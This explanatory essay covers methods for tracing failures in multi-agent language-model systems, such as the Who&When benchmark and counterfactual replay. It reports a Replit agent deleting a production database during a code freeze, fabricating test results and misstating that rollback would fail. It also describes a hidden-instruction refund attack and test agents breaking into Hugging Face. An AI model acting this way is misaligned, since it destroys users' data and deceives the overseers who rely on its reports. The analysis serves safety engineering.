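A software agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that acts through software tools. At each step, the model receives the task, the history so far and a list of tools, then writes a message or a command. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the history. This cycle repeats, sometimes for dozens of steps. In some systems, several agents share the work, so one may plan while others search the web or write code.

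An agent's log is unusually easy to read because it contains the commands and their results, often with the model's reasons in plain English. But it doesn't identify causes, and a task may fail for some other reason after the agent skips a check. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of 150 runs in which failures to verify results "appear frequently even in successful runs".

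### The Who&When benchmark

In 2025 Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs for testing whether language models can trace a failure to its source. For each run it gives the agent responsible and the step at which that agent made the "decisive error". The definition is a counterfactual. Let Z be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, as in *ReCast* (2026), a later paper on the same problem. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the system continue from there. The decisive error is then at step

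t* = the smallest t for which Z(run corrected at step t) = 1

This is the but-for test with an added rule for choosing among several steps that pass it.

The definition describes a re-run, but the labels come from several annotators who read the logs separately and then settled their differences by discussion. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the annotators were uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and initially disagreed on about 20 percent.

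Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model act as the judge:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one step at a time and stops when it identifies the decisive error.
- **Binary search:** the judge chooses the half of the log that contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports best accuracies of 53.5 percent for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2 percent for identifying the decisive step. Part of the gap arises because a log has far more steps than agents. A random guess is right 25 percent of the time among four agents but 3 percent of the time among 33 steps.

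Knowing which step went wrong matters more for deriving a required capability than knowing which agent failed. "The web-browsing agent failed" doesn't tell a developer what the agent should have been able to do. Blaming even a neighboring step can lead to the wrong repair. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund command only carried out the earlier decision, so a developer who blames the command might limit the size of refunds instead of making the agent resist instructions hidden in messages.

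### What higher scores mean

Scores have risen since then. The table gives the percentage of decisive steps that each method identified correctly. The original scores come from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) and the others from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). People designed the agent systems that produced the "hand-crafted" logs, and software assembled the systems that produced the other logs.

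| Method | Algorithm-generated logs | Hand-crafted logs |
|---|---|---|
| Original Who&When scores | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Step by step, with Anthropic's Opus 5 | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| Adaptive influence graphs, with Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

A newer model accounts for most of the gain on hand-crafted logs, although differences in set-up make the comparison rough. Instructions also affect the score. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and reminded the judge of the annotators' guidelines, GPT-4o's score on hand-crafted logs rose from 6 to 24 percent.

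Uncertain labels limit what can be concluded from any of these scores. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the hand-crafted cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In seven of those 14, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answers matched 53 percent of the clear labels and 7 percent of the uncertain ones. The groups are small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that some of the answers scored as mistakes were reasonable.

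*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that most failures have no single correct answer. Three hired experts marked every step that they thought contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16 percent were marked by all three, and 56 percent were marked by just one. Language models then ranked the steps, and their rankings matched the experts' level of agreement much better than chance. The paper concludes that the earlier poor scores were largely due to the benchmarks.

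That conclusion is only partly justified. Ranking steps is an easier test than naming one, because a ranking gets credit for including several plausible steps. If three experts agree that a step looks wrong, they may all have noticed the same harmless mistake. Their agreement helps a developer decide what to look at first, but it isn't evidence of what would have happened without the mistake.

A judge can also score well without identifying what caused the failure. If the labelled steps tend to fall in the same part of a log, always guessing that part will score well whatever the log contains. *Structural Baselines Matter* therefore measures how much a method improves on guessing by position. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on each of several newer benchmarks, a predictor that never compares one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1.

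### Replaying a run with one step changed

Re-running the agents tests the counterfactual directly. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. *AgenTracer* (2025) also injects errors, keeping an error only if the run then fails, and it replays failed runs with corrections. A small model trained on AgenTracer's examples beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18 percentage points.

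Injecting an error into a successful run provides good evidence that the error caused the resulting failure, because the original run succeeded without it. But injected errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own. A later agent might also have been able to catch the injected error, in which case correcting that agent's step would rescue the run too.

Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, starts from failures that occurred naturally. It divides a log into attempts, each beginning with a new plan. A language model proposes what went wrong in each attempt and edits the plan or an instruction at that point. DoVer then runs the agents from the edited step three times. The usual records of at least one of the agent systems lacked the information needed to do this. The published Who&When logs contained only messages, so the researchers had to rerun the tasks and save the full state at every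 step.

The edited runs succeeded 18 percent of the time on the Who&When tasks, 28 percent on an easier set and 49 percent on mathematics problems. When the researchers asked the model to criticise and revise its final answer on 26 failed tasks, it solved none of them.

Some of these rescues may have been luck. On the easier set, the agents had completed 19 of 45 tasks in the original runs, so some of the failed runs would probably have succeeded if re-run without any edit. DoVer treats a proposed cause as confirmed if at least two of three re-runs succeed. If unedited re-runs succeeded 20 percent of the time, about 10 percent of attempts would pass that test by chance, compared with the 35 percent that did pass. Unedited re-runs from the same step would measure the actual rate of chance success.

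The failures that DoVer could not explain are especially useful for finding missing capabilities. In one task, the agents had to find a paper linked at the bottom of an article. DoVer's edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. Ma and colleagues responded by adding a tool for scrolling to the bottom, and they also improved the handling of PDF files. DoVer's edits then solved three tasks on which they had previously been inconclusive. The agents used the new tools with edited instructions, so the result doesn't show that the tools alone would have been enough.

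A replay also has to restore everything that could affect the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed set of rules in place of a language model. Runs restored from the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved files had omitted the random number generator's position in its sequence, and restoring it removed the differences. The final result was the same in every case, so it is unclear how much such errors matter for real agents. Still, comparing a restored run with the original takes little effort, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no replay method for which the rate of agreement had been reported.

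The model that continues the run should also be the deployed model. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) warns that a repair may work for the model used to test it but fail for the deployed agent. It cites research in which a stronger model's estimates of whether a step helped or hurt agreed with a weaker model's actual results only 66 to 72 percent of the time.

### Two corrections that each work

Even a perfect replay may not identify one decisive error. Suppose a user asks a team of agents when the city museum opens on Monday 25 May, a public holiday, and tells them to email the answer to a tour group. The museum opens at noon that day. The invented log reads:

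| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the searcher for the museum's Monday opening time |
| 2 | Searcher | Opens a page that gives 10:00 for Mondays and links to holiday hours |
| 3 | Searcher | Reports 10:00 |
| 4 | Checker | Confirms that the page gives 10:00 for Mondays |
| 5 | Writer | Emails 10:00 to the group |

Only the planner and the checker received the user's request. If the planner had passed on the date, the searcher would have followed the link to the holiday hours. If the checker had compared the answer with the request, it would have noticed the date and sent the searcher back. Either correction would have prevented the failure, so the two mistakes are joint causes.

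Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the one at step 1 because it came earlier. Shah uses nearly the opposite rule and chooses the latest step at which a fresh decision could still rescue the run, which may be step 4. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if any of several proposed replacements rescues the run, so both steps could qualify. Because these rules can give different answers from the same facts, the "earliest" in the definition of a decisive error is a convention, useful for giving a benchmark one answer per log.

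Shah has a good reason for preferring the latest step with a clear effect. His method restarts the run at a chosen step many times, and the same model generates the rest of the run each time, with no correct action inserted. If the checker would detect the holiday in 30 percent of runs, restarting at step 2 gives it another chance to do so, and step 2 appears to affect the outcome even though the searcher did nothing different. Choosing the latest step avoids attributing the failure to the searcher in such cases. Shah also divides responsibility with Shapley values, as in the example of the two driving repairs, and gets nearly equal shares for a failure that required two wrong steps. So far he has validated both methods only on synthetic cases with known causes.

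The difference between deciding again and inserting a correction helps identify what capability is missing. If the checker notices the holiday in 30 of 100 fresh attempts, it has the ability but uses it unreliably, and a second check might help. If it never notices, and the run succeeds only with an inserted correction, it may need new instructions, more information or further training.

The choice of repair also depends on what goes wrong in other tasks. Making the planner always pass on dates would prevent this kind of mistake. A checker that compares every answer with the user's request would also catch mistakes from other sources, so it may be the better repair to start with, even though the decisive error is the planner's under the convention. A developer would need many logs to tell which repair is better.

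### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose service builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. The AI Incident Database summarises reports that the agent deleted a production database, which holds an application's real data, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The agent also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results.

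According to Fortune (2025), the agent wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he later said the app was a demonstration, though the deleted data were real and the episode had taken him about 100 hours of work. It adds that Replit was using one database for preview, testing and production at the time.

Several changes would each have prevented the loss or reduced it:

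| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The agent obeys the freeze | No deletion |
| The software requires Lemkin's approval for destructive commands | No deletion, if he refuses |
| The agent can reach only a test database | Test data lost, live data safe |
| The agent describes the backups correctly | Data deleted but probably restored sooner |

Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error in this case would be the command that deleted the database, or an earlier step that made the agent issue it. The shared database could not be the decisive error, because methods of this kind consider only the agents' actions, a limit that *ReCast* states explicitly. Yet the shared database passes the but-for test as clearly as the agent's disobedience does, and Replit had much more direct control over it. An investigator who looked only for the decisive error would miss the remedy that Replit chose.

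### What the agent's explanation is worth

Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked why the deletion had happened, one of the agent's replies was that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The model wrote this after the event, in answer to a question. The explanation may match what led to the deletion, or it may only be a plausible way to continue the conversation, since people often describe mistakes in such terms. A requirement derived from it, such as staying calm when something unexpected happens, might therefore not address the actual cause.

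The agent's error about the rollback was also direct evidence that its statements were unreliable. Lemkin could check that claim by trying a rollback. A statement about the agent's own inner workings is much harder to check and deserves less trust.

Reasons that a model writes before it acts are somewhat better evidence, because they become part of the history from which it chooses its next action, but they can still omit what matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they were presented this way. A person reading a single log could not tell that the apparent source of a claim had made this difference.

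To test the panic explanation, Replit would have to restore the project as it stood before the deletion, remove whatever supposedly caused the panic, and re-run the agent many times. If the agent then deleted the database much less often, the explanation would at least have identified the right trigger. Motive is hard to infer even with investigators on site. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attempted to account for their behavior. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR reconstructed a motive, which was to understand how the test was scored, but found that 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed.

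### Obeying a freeze or separating the data

The obvious required capability is obeying a freeze. To make this testable, Replit would have to specify which actions the freeze forbids, how long the agent must comply, and how often it may fail. Lemkin had given the instruction repeatedly, so stating it once more would probably not be enough. As with the school buses, Replit would need a very large number of sessions without a violation to show that violations are very rare, and it would have to repeat the tests for a new model.

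Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a restriction instead. The Stack reports that two days after Lemkin's post, he wrote that the company had begun separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically". Like Waymo's restrictions on freeways, this remedy works whatever the cause of the failure, because an agent that works on a test copy can misunderstand, forget or ignore a freeze without destroying live data.

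Separating test data from live data prevents this failure "categorically" only if the agent has no other route to the live data, such as a password stored in the project's files. Developers also have to move changes into production eventually, and a change that works on ten rows of test data could still erase a million real ones. They therefore also need a review before release and a backup that people know how to restore. Masad also announced improvements to rollback.

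Separating the databases doesn't make the agent obey a code freeze, either. Replit was developing a "planning-only" mode for that purpose, in which users can discuss changes without putting live code at risk. If the software withholds every tool that can change something, permissions enforce the freeze whether or not the model complies. This was probably a better remedy than training the agent to obey, if users remember to switch it on.

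An agent still has to follow instructions where restricting it would make it useless. An email agent, for example, has to send messages to real people, and a backup can't undo a sent message. For such actions, a developer can require a person's approval or show that the agent follows instructions reliably enough to act without it.

None of these remedies addresses the fabricated test results, because an agent confined to a test database can still falsely report that every test passed. Replit could show users the results directly from the software that runs the tests, so that they don't have to rely on the agent's account.
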